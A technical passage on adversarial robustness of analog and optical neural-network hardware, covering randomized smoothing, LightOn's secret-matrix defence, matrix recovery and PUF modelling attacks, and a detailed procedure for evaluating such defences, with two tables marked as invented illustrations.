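A chip's own noise can replace $\eta$ only if its distribution is known. The formula assumes Gaussian noise of a known strength that doesn't depend on the input. If the real $\sigma$ is 0.20 instead of 0.25 and the probabilities stay as measured, the true radius is 0.256, so a certificate for 0.32 is false. Even departures from the assumptions as small as digital rounding can matter. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2023) shows that rounding can produce a certificate for a radius of 1.26 when an adversarial input exists at 0.8.

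The noise must also be strong enough, and read noise of around 2% is tiny compared with the noise used in smoothing. If it acted like input noise with $\sigma = 0.02$, the largest certifiable radius would be about 0.08. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by less than half of one brightness step.

The noise must also enter at the right place. Smoothing adds noise to the input, while a crossbar's noise arises in its weights and column outputs. Noise on the weights is unsuitable because it vanishes where the input is zero. Noise on the first layer's outputs could work. The designer would certify a radius for that layer's output and divide it by the largest factor by which the layer can amplify a change in its input. If that factor is 4, a radius of 0.32 at the output guarantees 0.08 at the input. Voltage loss along the wires would complicate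 this, because the designer would need an upper limit on the factor for the real, distorted layer.

The statistical bound also assumes that the 100,000 runs are independent. When part of the noise fluctuates slowly, runs in quick succession share it, and the estimate of $p_A$ may be much less certain than the bound implies. The noise on different columns must be independent as well, or its correlations must be known.

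Finally, the noise distribution has to stay the same between certification and use. Drift makes this harder on phase-change chips. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that noise on real analog hardware varies over time, for example with temperature, and adapts its training method to allow for this. Training can aim for a network that tolerates a range of noise levels, but a certificate would have to use the weakest guarantee over that range.

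Better noise sources may be possible. Zhao, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Memory Perspective for Probabilistic Trustworthy AI*, set out what memory hardware needs to supply random numbers for AI, including an adjustable distribution and freedom from bias, correlation and drift. They explain that when the same device stores a weight and generates the noise, its physics ties the mean and the spread together, so a designer cannot set them separately. Separate noise circuits give more control but take up more space. The noise is then a component that someone has designed and can specify, rather than a by-product of imprecise hardware.

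No one appears to have published a robustness certificate based on the noise of an analog inference chip. *Transforming memristor noises into computational innovations*, by Ding, Ren and colleagues, reviews ways to use the noise of resistive devices in computation. The closest attempts at a certificate, however, come from quantum computing. *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries* (2020) derives a bound from depolarisation, a common type of noise in quantum circuits, and the bound improves as the noise grows. *Certified Robustness of Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Examples through Quantum Noise*, by Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2022), derives a bound from random rotations added to the circuit and supports it with simulations that use noise from a seven-qubit IBM device. Both bounds depend on a precise mathematical description of the noise.

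A less elegant method could give an analog chip a certificate today. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows $f$ itself to be random, so a digital processor could add Gaussian noise to copies of the image, run each copy on the chip and count the votes. The chip's read noise would not invalidate the guarantee if it were independent from run to run, but the guarantee would come entirely from the digital noise. The chip would also have to run about 100 times for each prediction, and 100,000 times to certify one.

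## Secret physical parameters as a defence

Some random values in hardware are fixed, unlike read noise, but they can still hinder an attacker as long as nobody has recorded them. In 2021, researchers at the Paris company LightOn proposed a defence of this kind, which they called parameter obfuscation. The secret is a large random matrix inside the company's optical processor.

### A matrix made of scattered light

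The processor multiplies by scattering light. An array of tiny mirrors imprints a pattern of ones and zeros on a laser beam, the beam passes through a cloudy material such as white paint, and a camera records the speckles that come out. Light from every mirror reaches every camera pixel, with a strength and a delay that depend on the random structure of the material. For an input pattern $x$, the camera records

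$$y = |Ux|^2.$$

Each entry of the matrix $U$ is a complex number that gives the strength and phase (the delay, as a fraction of a wave) of the light that reaches one pixel from one mirror. The square appears because a camera measures only brightness. *LightOn Optical Processing Unit* (2021), the company's own description, lists up to a million inputs, up to two million outputs and 1,900 multiplications a second on 30 watts.

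Nobody chooses the entries of $U$, but engineers know that the entries follow a bell-shaped distribution. That is enough for the many algorithms that work with any random matrix, provided the matrix stays the same. *Kernel computations from large-scale random features obtained by Optical Processing Units* (2019) describes the process as deterministic and reproducible for a fixed material.

With a single pixel and two mirrors whose entries are 1 and $i$ (equal strength, a quarter of a wave apart), each mirror alone gives a brightness of 1, and both together give $|1+i|^2 = 2$. If the second entry were 1, both together would give 4, and if it were −1, they would give 0. Someone who can set the mirrors and read the camera can therefore work out relative phases that the camera doesn't record.

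### Training around the processor

Ordinary training needs the entries of $U$ to calculate how the layers in front of the processor should change. Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, avoided this with a method called direct feedback alignment. They took VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and put the processor in place of the middle one of its last three layers. In the white-box tests, the layer in front produced 512 numbers, a rounding step turned each into a 0 or a 1, the processor turned these into 8,000 brightness values, and a last layer chose the class. One training step works as follows:

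1. Run an image forward through the whole network, including the optical processor.
2. Train the last layer in the usual way.
3. Multiply the error $e$ (the predicted class probabilities minus the correct ones) by a fixed random matrix $B$, and use $Be$ as the training signal for the layer in front of the processor.
4. Pass this signal back through the earlier layers in the usual way.

$B$ is unrelated to $U$, but the method works because the weights gradually adapt until $Be$ points in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. The trained network was about as accurate on ordinary images as one without the processor.

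### Tests with the matrix withheld

Cappelli and colleagues then attacked the network with PGD, giving the attacker every weight except $U$. One version used $Be$ in place of the gradient. Another used BPDA, substituting a smooth function for the rounding and an unrelated random matrix for $U$. Accuracy under attack was 20 to 40 points higher than that of an ordinary VGG-16 attacked with exact gradients. BPDA did no better than $Be$.

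BPDA predictably failed, because an unrelated random matrix resembles $U$ only in its distribution, which makes the gradient close to random for every layer in front of the processor. The 20 to 40 points don't show that the processor reduces the number of images that fool the network, since the attacker had not tried to learn $U$ and the ordinary network faced a much stronger attack. Cappelli and colleagues nevertheless take the result as confirmation that the defence is "robust by design".

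They also ran attacks that need no knowledge of $U$. For the black-box attacks, they simulated the processor and allowed 15,000 queries and a budget of 8/256. The strongest of the three, the parsimonious attack, searches over combinations of changes to blocks of pixels. They identified what caused each gain by removing parts of the defence one at a time.

| Attack | Processor | Effect of the defence | Cause, from the removal tests |
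|---|---|---|---|
| Best black-box attack | Simulated | 70% success on CIFAR-10 instead of 100% | Rounding and random projection together |
| Transfer from another network | Real | 15 to 45 points more accuracy on CIFAR-10 | The training method |

Cappelli and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy explains neither gain. A digital processor with a published random matrix should resist black-box attacks equally well, and they in effect tested one, since they simulated the optical processor. Some of that resistance may also come from the rounding, which can hide fooling images because many small changes leave the scores unchanged and give the attack no feedback.

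### How much of the matrix an attacker needs

Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) conceded in a follow-up, *ROPUST*, that parameter obfuscation alone falls short of adversarial training, and combined the two. They took nine robust networks from RobustBench, a public collection, and replaced each network's final classifier with an optical one. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose for all nine, though the attacker again calculated gradients using an unrelated random matrix.

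When the attacker was also given $U$, robust accuracy in simulation dropped sharply. The network was the same in both cases, so the images that fooled it had always been within the budget, and the lost protection had come entirely from the attacker not knowing $U$.

They then studied an attacker with partial knowledge, who calculates gradients with

$$U' = \alpha U + (1-\alpha)R,$$

where $R$ is an unrelated random matrix. At $\alpha = 0$ the attacker knows nothing, and at $\alpha = 1$ everything. They also varied how many columns of the matrix the attacker knew at all. Protection collapsed abruptly as knowledge grew, and Cappelli and colleagues note that crude knowledge seems to be enough.

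A rough calculation suggests why. If $U$ and $R$ are independent and equally spread, the correlation between $U'$ and $U$ is

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}},$$

which is 0.32 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and 0.71 at $\alpha = 0.5$. PGD follows only the signs of the gradient. If the gradient values are bell-shaped and have about the same correlation, one step raises the loss about $\rho$ times as much as a step with exact gradients. An attacker whose matrix is half noise would therefore still get about 70% of the full effect.

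Cappelli and colleagues reply that real recovery methods don't give an attacker enough knowledge to make the protection collapse. These methods search for a matrix that reproduces the processor's outputs, and such a matrix may differ a lot from $U$. They place a leading recovery method in a region of their attacker-knowledge chart where ROPUST loses some robustness but is still more robust than the original networks.

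The weakness in this argument is that two matrices can differ in every entry and compute the same function. Multiply both entries of the two-mirror example by $i$, which gives $i$ and −1. The brightnesses are still 1, 1 and 2. An attacker who recovered these entries would have the wrong matrix and the right gradients. More generally, for inputs of 0 and 1, the brightness at a pixel with entries $u_1, u_2, \dots$ is

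$$y = \sum_j |u_j|^2 x_j + 2\sum_{j<k} \mathrm{Re}(u_j u_k^*)\, x_j x_k,$$

where $u_k^*$ is $u_k$ with the sign of its imaginary part reversed. The coefficients in this formula also determine the gradient. A recovered matrix that predicts the outputs accurately for a wide variety of patterns must have nearly the right coefficients, whatever its entries look like. A poor fit would still weaken the attack, so the ROPUST result may hold for the precision that the recovery method reached. Running the recovery on a real processor and attacking with the resulting matrix would be a more direct test than placing the method on a chart.

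### The cost of recovering the matrix

In mid-2019, Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues (2019), in *Don't take it lightly*, wrote that estimating such a matrix could take days, and that even the latest methods took hours for moderate sizes. A few months later, the same four researchers, one of them from LightOn, reduced this to minutes in *Fast Optical System Identification by Numerical Interferometry* (2019). On one matrix, an earlier method took 200 minutes and theirs took 6. They ran it on measurements from LightOn's own processor, which customers could use over the internet:

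1. Send in a set of known probe patterns, a few reference patterns called anchors, and the differences between them.
2. Treat each output, before the camera squares it, as a point on a plane. The brightness produced by a difference between two patterns is the squared distance between their points.
3. Locate each probe's point from its distances to at least three anchors, much as a phone finds its position from its distances to satellites. This restores the missing phases.
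4. With the phases known, solve ordinary linear equations for the matrix.

The computing time grows as $MN \log N$ for $N$ inputs and $M$ outputs. Cappelli and colleagues cite 72 minutes for about $10^4$ inputs and $10^5$ outputs at a relative error of 32%. They expect halving the error to take four times as long, so reaching 8% would take about 19 hours. They say this takes a lot of computation.

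These figures are for a much larger matrix than the one used in ROPUST and the earlier white-box tests, which had 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. Scaling by $MN\log N$ gives estimates of about 12 seconds instead of 72 minutes, and about 3 minutes instead of 19 hours, assuming the same constants apply at the smaller size. A measured time supports these estimates. Gupta and colleagues recovered a matrix with 1,024 inputs and 32,768 outputs in 58 seconds, which scales down to about 6 seconds. With their settings, a matrix with 512 inputs would also need roughly 31,000 patterns, or 16 seconds of the processor's time.

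Gupta and colleagues used each recovered matrix to reconstruct an image from its speckles, and the 32% is the error of an image, not of the matrix. That error depended partly on how many camera pixels they had for each input. With the smaller matrix, it was 10.2%.

Recovery is even easier if the processor returns $Ux$ instead of its square. *Light-in-the-loop* (2020) describes a processor that does this by mixing the scattered light with a reference beam, and *Compressive Clustering with an Optical Processing Unit* (2022) treats finding the matrix of a linear processor as routine calibration. Switching on one mirror at a time would then reveal all 512 columns of $U$ in about a quarter of a second.

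### What happened to physically unclonable functions

Hardware designers had relied on secrets of this sort before. Physically unclonable functions, the fingerprint circuits mentioned earlier, include a "strong" type. Anyone can send this type a challenge, usually a string of bits, and read the response. A chip proves its identity by responding correctly, and there are too many possible challenges for an attacker to record every response.

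Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, showed that an attacker can learn to predict the responses from a small sample. In a common design, the arbiter, two electrical signals race through a chain of stages. Each bit of the challenge decides whether the signals swap paths in one stage, and the response records which arrives first. A circuit with 64 stages has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ challenges. But the delays in the stages simply add up, so the response is

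$$t = \mathrm{sgn}\left(w^{T}\Phi(C)\right),$$

where $\Phi(C)$ is a list of numbers that anyone can calculate from the challenge $C$, and $w$ contains only 65 unknowns. Logistic regression, a basic statistical method, learned a simulated circuit from 2,555 responses in 0.13 seconds and then predicted 99% of new ones correctly. Real chips later gave very similar results.

Designers made the circuits harder to learn by combining the outputs of several arbiters. Learning took under four minutes with four arbiters and 31 hours with six. But each added arbiter made the responses less reliable, so designers could not keep adding more. Errors in the attacker's data helped the defender only a little, since the attacker could make up for them by collecting three or four times as many responses. Products were vulnerable too. In slides for a talk, Becker describes a software copy of a commercial identification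 tag that the test software accepted as genuine.

One of these devices was almost the same as LightOn's processor. In *Optical PUFs Reloaded* (2013), Rührmair, Hilgers and colleagues built it from a laser, a liquid-crystal mask with 225 switchable blocks, glass beads set in glue, and a camera. They sent in 53,701 random challenges out of a possible $2^{225}$ and fitted the coefficients of the brightness formula by linear regression, without recovering any phases. The predicted images differed from the real ones by 1.23% on average, compared with 0.80% between two readings of the same challenge.

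The same method should work on the processor in the ROPUST tests. With 225 blocks, the formula has 25,425 coefficients per pixel, so the team used about two challenges per coefficient. With 512 inputs, the formula has 131,328 coefficients per pixel, and the same ratio would require about 277,000 patterns, which would take the processor two and a half minutes. The result would be what an attacker needs to compute the gradient. It could also be less precise than a copy of a fingerprint, which has to get the responses right, because an attack on a network needs only a rough gradient.

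Noise adds little protection. Albright, Gelfand and Dixon (2023) proved in *Polynomial Bounds for Learning Noisy Optical Physical Unclonable Functions* that regression can learn such devices to any precision despite measurement noise. Their upper limit on the number of challenges needed grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs raises it about sixteenfold. They compare the task to learning with errors, a problem that underlies some newer encryption and also consists of noisy linear equations. Regression fails on the encryption problem because the results wrap around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock, which a camera's readings don't do.

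Not every optical device is easy to learn. Rührmair and colleagues failed to learn an older design in which the laser moves, and nobody has settled whether materials that respond to light in a strongly nonlinear way can be learned. Designers still propose devices meant to resist machine learning. *Designing a Photonic Physically Unclonable Function Having Resilience to Machine Learning Attacks* (2024) describes one, and *Optimal performance of simple low-cost optical physical unclonable functions* (Akriotou, Bartsokas and colleagues, 2025) describes another, a simple scattering device. Any claim that a new design resists learning needs its own test, but LightOn's processor is of a type that regression has already learned.

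For that type, Rührmair and colleagues recommend keeping the raw images inside a secure enclosure and processing them before anyone sees them. A fingerprint circuit can scramble its response with a hash, a function whose output reveals almost nothing about its input. A neural network layer can't hash its output, because the next layer uses the information that the hash would hide.

### Whether the matrix is a key

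$U$ is more like a cryptographic key than a crossbar's errors are. LightOn publishes how its processor works and leaves only the entries of $U$ unknown, as Kerckhoffs's principle allows. The entries are random, and the owner can replace them by changing the wavelength of the light, though the classifier must then be retrained. The defence is therefore more than security through obscurity, but $U$ is a weak key.

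Cappelli and colleagues suggest changing $U$ regularly, so that attackers never have time to recover it. Retraining a ROPUST classifier took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. By the estimates above, an attacker with access to the optical processor could recover the new matrix in less time. A larger matrix would slow the attacker. At a million inputs and a million outputs, the same scaling gives about 75 days at the lower precision, and the matrix alone would fill 8 terabytes. But the recovery time grows only slightly faster than the number of entries, and nobody has tested the defence at that size.

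How well $U$ stays hidden depends on the attacker. Someone who breaks into the computer that controls the processor will not find $U$ stored in a file, but can recover it by sending patterns to the processor and reading the camera. Cappelli and colleagues stress that $U$ remains unknown even after such a break-in, yet they acknowledge in their supplement that this access is enough to recover it.

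A remote user is in a much worse position, because they see only the network's final answers and can't choose the patterns that reach the processor. Keeping $U$ unknown does hinder this attacker's gradient attacks, but so would keeping the weights of an ordinary digital layer on a guarded server. In either case, the remote user can still try black-box attacks, the best of which fooled the simulated optical network 70% of the time.

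## How to evaluate a defence that relies on unknown hardware behaviour

LightOn's defence looked strong until Cappelli and colleagues gave a simulated attacker the secret matrix. A sound test includes that experiment from the start, checks that the attack was strong enough, and uses controls to identify the source of any remaining protection.

### State the claim

The tester should write down the claim and the attacker's access before running anything, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. For a crossbar chip, the tester might write, "With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the chip still classifies 60% of test images correctly on an average run. The attacker knows the weights, owns another chip of the same model, and can query this one 10,000 times but not open it." An experiment can refute a claim this specific, whereas "analog noise improves robustness" is too vague to test.

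The claim must also include a rule for counting an image that causes a wrong answer on only some runs, because whether one wrong answer in 20 tries matters depends on the product.

### Measure accuracy without an attack

Accuracy varies between runs and between programmings, so a tester has to measure both. In 1,000 simulated repeats, Lammie and colleagues found that fixed and fresh noise of about the same strength lowered accuracy equally on average, but accuracy varied more between repeats when the noise was fixed. Fresh noise partly averages out over a test set, whereas an unlucky set of programming errors affects every image. Testing one chip after a single programming can therefore give a misleading result. A reasonable minimum is to program the chip five times, run the whole test set 20 times after each, and record the answer for every image on every run.

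These records matter because analog errors don't affect all images equally. Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026), in *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, looked for a way to predict which images an analog chip will get wrong. They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes around an image $x$ with correct class $y$:

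$$\text{curv}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert \nabla_x L(x+hv_i,y) - \nabla_x L(x,y)\right\rVert_2.$$

Each $v_i$ is a random list of +1s and −1s, with one entry for each input value. The calculation used ten such lists and a step $h$ of 0.001. It needs only the exact software network, not the chip.

They then ran the networks on IBM's simulator with converter rounding, weight noise, and the noise and drift of phase-change memory. They counted analog-only failures, which are images that the exact network classifies correctly and the simulated chip gets wrong. They compared the counts for the tenth of images with the lowest curvature and the tenth with the highest.

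| Network and images | Failures, lowest curvature | Failures, highest curvature |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.14% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.34% | 13.75% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 2.67% | 29.74% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 8.54% | 44.4% |

The simulated ResNet-50 failed on almost all ImageNet inputs (97.76% and 99.3%), so the comparison on that dataset is of little use. Sharma and colleagues programmed the weights once per configuration and did not retrain the networks to tolerate noise, so a well-prepared chip should fail less often.

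The study includes no adversarial attack, but its findings affect how to interpret attack success rate, which excludes images that the chip already misclassifies. These images tend to have high curvature and are plausibly also easier to attack, so excluding them may make the chip look more robust than it is. The tester can avoid this by comparing platforms on one common set of images that all of them classify correctly on nearly every run. Because a common set leaves out the hardest images, the tester should also report robust accuracy over the full test set.

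### Attack at every level of knowledge

The tester next attacks the chip at each level of knowledge that the threat model covers, from an attacker who assumes exact arithmetic to one who has measured this chip's errors. The difference in attack success between levels shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy. At each level, the attacker should also try the adversarial images from the levels below, so that extra knowledge can never make the attack look weaker.

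Every attack needs enough computation, or the defence may look stronger than it is. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, and that earlier work found ten random starting points effective. They suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate rises. On a noisy chip, the tester also has to average more noise draws at each step, preferably while increasing the number of steps. In experiments by Popovic and colleagues with a budget of 2/255, weight noise seemed to help DeiT-S against a single-step attack that averaged five draws, with 54.40% accuracy against 53.27% without the noise. Against a ten-step attack that averaged the same number of draws, the noisy network did worse, at 40.60% against 42.33%. A tester who had tried averaging only with the single-step attack would have wrongly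 concluded that the noise helped.

A practical rule is to double the number of steps, restarts and draws together until the success rate rises by less than its statistical error. High-curvature images may also need a smaller step size, because their gradients become inaccurate over a shorter distance.

### Attack the chip without gradients

The tester should also run attacks that use only the chip's scores or labels, since these don't depend on a proxy model. But ordinary versions of these attacks can fail on noisy hardware for reasons unrelated to robustness.

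*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) shows how wrong labels can mislead HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the network's winning label. HopSkipJump starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and runs a binary search between that image and the original to find the boundary where the label changes. It then samples random points nearby to estimate which way the boundary faces, takes a step, and repeats the search. One wrong label during the binary search can send it to the wrong place.

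The PopSkipJump version of the attack keeps a running estimate of where the boundary is and how noisy the answers are. It uses this to choose the most informative next query and to decide how many random points it needs. Both attacks were tested on handwritten digits, with a share of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. The table gives the median size of the per-pixel change that each attack needed, so smaller is better for the attacker.

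| Wrong labels | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, best of three votes | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

When one label in 20 was wrong, the network looked almost four times as robust to HopSkipJump, although its decision boundary had not changed. The three-vote version of HopSkipJump used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and still did worse.

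Noise only modestly increases the number of samples an attacker needs until the answers become almost useless. A formula from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues implies that if each answer is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, estimating the boundary's direction equally well takes $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many samples as with noiseless answers, which is 1.2 times as many at 5% and 25 times as many at 40%. At the highest noise levels they tried, an attack could need a million queries. They also attacked several published random defences and found them barely more robust than the same networks without the randomness.

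One argument against using robust accuracy to compare noise levels is that noise changes it even with no attack. The proposed alternative is the distance from the original image to the point where the correct and wrong answers are equally likely. This distance is a good measure of whether noise has moved the decision boundary, but it ignores the occasional errors that a user of the chip would see, so a tester should report both the distance and robust accuracy.

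### Check that the attacks could have succeeded

A simple way to check whether an attack works is to run it with a very large limit on how much it can change the image. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every value by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. With no limit, the attacker can substitute an image of another class, and accuracy should fall to zero. On a noisy chip, it may stop slightly above zero because the chip sometimes misclassifies the substitute as the original class. If accuracy levels off much higher, the attack is broken.

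The test that Zimmermann and colleagues developed, which plants fooling inputs for the attack to find, is more demanding, and a tester could adapt it to a chip:

1. Take one test image and create many altered copies, some well inside the budget and some at its edge.
2. Run them all on the chip several times and record the values that enter the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer in software to separate the inner copies from those at the edge. Each edge copy that it recognises on nearly every run is now a known fooling input.
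4. Run the original attack on the chip with this new last layer.
5. Try the same number of random changes. If they succeed as often as the attack, the planted inputs were too easy to find.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas and colleagues propose another check, an exhaustive search of a small region. They allow changes only along one to six randomly chosen directions, try every point on a grid, and then run PGD in the same region for comparison. On a network with a defence known to obfuscate gradients, the grid search found 95% of the images that at least one method could fool, while PGD from one starting point found only 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. The method requires a deterministic network, so for analog hardware it works best in a simulator with the noise frozen.

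### Find the source of the protection

If the chip still resists attack after all this, three controls can help to explain why.

Comparing the chip with a digital network that has lost the same amount of accuracy shows whether the protection comes only from lower accuracy. The tester starts from the same trained weights as the chip and degrades them, for example by rounding, until the digital network's accuracy without an attack matches the chip's. The weights should come from the same training because differences in training can outweigh differences in hardware. This may be why Lv and colleagues found their simulated chip less robust than a graphics processor. The digital accelerator in the experiments by Lammie and colleagues was close to a matched control, but it was 2.25 points more accurate than the physical chip.

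A tester can find out whether a chip's errors remove adversarial inputs or only hide them by attacking a simulator with exactly the same errors. The tester measures the chip's effective weights, copies them into software without read noise, attacks the copy using exact gradients, and then runs the resulting images on the real chip. If the images fool the copy but not the chip, either read noise is protecting the chip or the copy doesn't reproduce some of the chip's behaviour.

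Testers can separate the effect of unpredictability from other effects by using fixed noise instead of fresh noise. They freeze one draw of the noise in the simulator and attack twice, once with an attacker who knows the draw and once with an attacker who doesn't.

The following robust accuracies are invented to show how the controls fit together.

| Network | Attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
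| Exact digital | Knows everything | 30% |
| Digital, same accuracy loss as the chip | Knows everything | 32% |
| Simulator, fixed errors | Knows the errors | 33% |
| Simulator, fixed errors | Doesn't know the errors | 50% |
| Simulator, fixed errors and fresh noise | Knows all but the next draw | 38% |
| Physical chip | Assumes exact arithmetic | 52% |

The chip seems to gain 22 points over the exact network. But in the simulator, 17 points depend on the attacker not knowing the fixed errors. Once the attacker knows them, the simulator is one point better than the digital control. Fresh noise adds five points, which could be real protection or a sign that the attack needs more averaging. With these results, a defender could claim some protection against uninformed attackers, but very little inherent robustness.

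### Build a transfer table

Defenders often claim that an attack on one analog chip won't work on another. A tester can check this by making altered images on each of several chips and running each set on all the others.

Roy and colleagues published results that amount to single rows of such a table, each showing how one attack performed on their three simulated crossbars. A substitute attack built on the least ideal crossbar left 1.27% accuracy on that crossbar, and 1.45% and 1.95% on the other two, so building it on the wrong crossbar made almost no difference. Another row is easy to misread. A 30-query Square attack built on the 32 by 32 crossbar left 66.6% accuracy there but 64.1% on the least ideal crossbar. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the attack worked better on the least ideal crossbar, because that crossbar also makes more mistakes without an attack. Comparing attacks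 on the same target, by reading down a column, is safer.

The next table is also invented. It gives attack success rates for 1,000 images that a digital processor and three chips of the same design all classify correctly when not under attack.

| Images made on | Digital | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target (random changes of equal size) | 1% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Digital processor | 90% | 52% | 55% | 49% |
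| Chip A | 70% | 84% | 61% | 58% |
| Chip B | 72% | 60% | 86% | 63% |
| Chip C | 69% | 59% | 62% | 82% |
| Chips A and B together | 78% | 80% | 81% | 76% |

Images made on the digital processor fool it 90% of the time but fool the chips only 52% of the time on average. These results would support the claim that the chips resist an attacker who ignores the hardware.

When the attacker works on the target chip, the average attack success rate is 84%, only six percentage points below the rate on the digital processor. These results would give little support to a claim of inherent robustness.

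The claim that attacks are specific to one chip would be partly right. Images made on one chip fool that chip 84% of the time and another chip about 60% of the time, which is still useful to an attacker. In the bottom row, an attacker who looks for images that fool both A and B succeeds on C 76% of the time without access to C. Measuring C directly raises this to only 82%. Keeping C's errors secret therefore protects about six images in 100, and a claim that outsiders cannot attack many chips at once would be wrong.

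The table can also show that the search for adversarial images was too weak. If images made on chip B fool chip A more often than images made on A do, the attack on A needs more work. With three chips, the tester should also leave out each one in turn, since chip C may be unusual.

### Count errors on noisy hardware

Noise causes some errors that have nothing to do with the attack. To separate these from the errors the attack causes, the tester runs three versions of each image several times: the original, one with a random change of the same size, and the adversarial one. Suppose the chip gets these wrong on 1, 2 and 11 of 20 runs, respectively. The error rate is then 55% with the adversarial change and 10% with the random one, a difference of 45 percentage points due to the attack.

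Twenty runs are enough for averages but not for claims about repeated tries. If an image never fools the chip in 20 runs, it could still fool the chip as often as 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs in which the image never fools the chip.

On deterministic hardware, the tester can measure the worst case by counting each image on which any attack succeeds. On a chip whose output varies between runs, this overstates how often the best attack succeeds. If five attacks each produce an image that fools the chip on 10% of runs, and the tester runs each image once, at least one will succeed 41% of the time. The tester should use one set of runs to pick the best attack for each original image and a new set to measure that attack's success rate.

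Repeated runs of the same image are not independent evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a standard error for grouped results of this kind, which statisticians call clustered. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) concerns tests of language models, but the formula applies equally well if each image is a group and each run is a result:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \left(SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})\right)^{1/2}.$$

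Here $s_{i,c}$ is 1 if run $i$ of image $c$ fools the chip and 0 otherwise, $\bar{s}$ is the average, $n$ is the total number of runs, and $SE$ is the ordinary standard error. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of 10,000 runs, with ten runs for each of 1,000 images. The ordinary standard error is 0.5 percentage points, but if every image gives the same result on all ten of its runs, the correct standard error is 1.6 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library, also accounts for this grouping, but does so by randomly resampling whole groups instead of single results.

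Comparisons between platforms should use the same images on both. The paired standard error in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) depends only on how the difference in scores varies from item to item. Suppose an attack fools a digital control on 450 of 1,000 images and the chip on 420. With separate sets of images, the 95% interval for the difference is 3 points plus or minus 4.3, which includes zero. With the same images, if the attack fools only the control on 70 and only the chip on 40, the interval narrows to 3 points plus or minus 2.

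Testers with little chip time may use only 50 or 100 images. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual confidence interval, the average plus or minus about two standard errors, with fewer than a few hundred data points. For grouped data, it instead uses a model that gives each group its own success rate.

Testing more images cannot make up for testing too few chips. In the invented transfer table, attacks made on the target chip itself succeeded 84%, 86% and 82% of the time on three chips. With only three chips, the 95% interval for the average chip of that design runs from about 79% to 89%, even if the tester had used a million images.

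### Handle drift and report the cost

Lammie and colleagues alternated each altered image with its original, so that drift affected both about equally. This keeps the comparison fair but doesn't help an attacker whose measurements are going out of date. During a long attack, the tester should re-measure the effective weights and run a fixed set of ordinary images every hour or so to check for falling accuracy. Drift slows with age, so it is sensible to run full tests an hour, a day, a week and a month after programming. Rerunning the old altered images each time also shows how long an attack keeps working.

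A success rate is more useful to a buyer if the report also gives the number of queries the attack used and the time it took. An attack with 100 steps, 20 queries per step and 10 restarts uses 20,000 queries per image. If the chip can process 1,000 images a second, that takes 20 seconds per image, or 5.6 hours for 1,000 images. A million-query attack would take 17 minutes per image and almost 12 days for 1,000 images, long enough for drift to matter. The tester should count measurements of the chip's internal signals separately, because they require a different kind of access from ordinary queries. If the report includes a graph of success against queries, a buyer whose product allows only 1,000 queries can find the success rate at that limit.

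### Testing without a chip

Few researchers have an analog chip, let alone three, but much of this procedure needs only a simulator. Sharma and colleagues used IBM's open-source simulator to test all eight combinations of three types of non-ideality. Unlike a chip, a simulator can also freeze the noise or produce 100 copies of a design, each with different programming errors.

A simulator can only test the errors built into it. The chip model that Lammie and colleagues used has no systematic voltage loss, and GENIEx has no random noise, so a tester could combine the two. Simulated noise also needs to be drawn independently for each image. The IBM team's model drew it once per batch, so images in the same batch would share it.

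People who have the chips could close much of the remaining gap by publishing each chip's measured weights and noise, which would let anyone build a proxy model of a real device. They could also run altered images that others send as files and return the answers. LightOn already gave customers access to its processor over the internet. Lammie and colleagues offer their data and code on reasonable request, but open release would be better. Rebuilding a chip would be much harder than rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences, which Carlini and colleagues say took Athalye and colleagues five times as long as evaluating them.

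If nobody outside the original team can run any part of the test, the result may still be correct, but it should carry less weight. Results from simulation alone are useful if the claim is about the simulated design and not about chips in general.

### Reporting checklist

- The exact claim, the perturbation budget, and the attacker's knowledge and access
- Whether success means an average over runs or one wrong answer in a stated number of tries
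- Accuracy without an attack, and how much it varies between runs, programmings and chips
- Results at every level of knowledge, with all attack settings
- Evidence that success stopped rising with more steps, restarts, noise draws and queries
- Results with a very large budget and with planted fooling inputs
- Results of the three controls, and a transfer table if the claim covers more than one chip
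- The number of images, runs and chips, with intervals that allow for repeated runs
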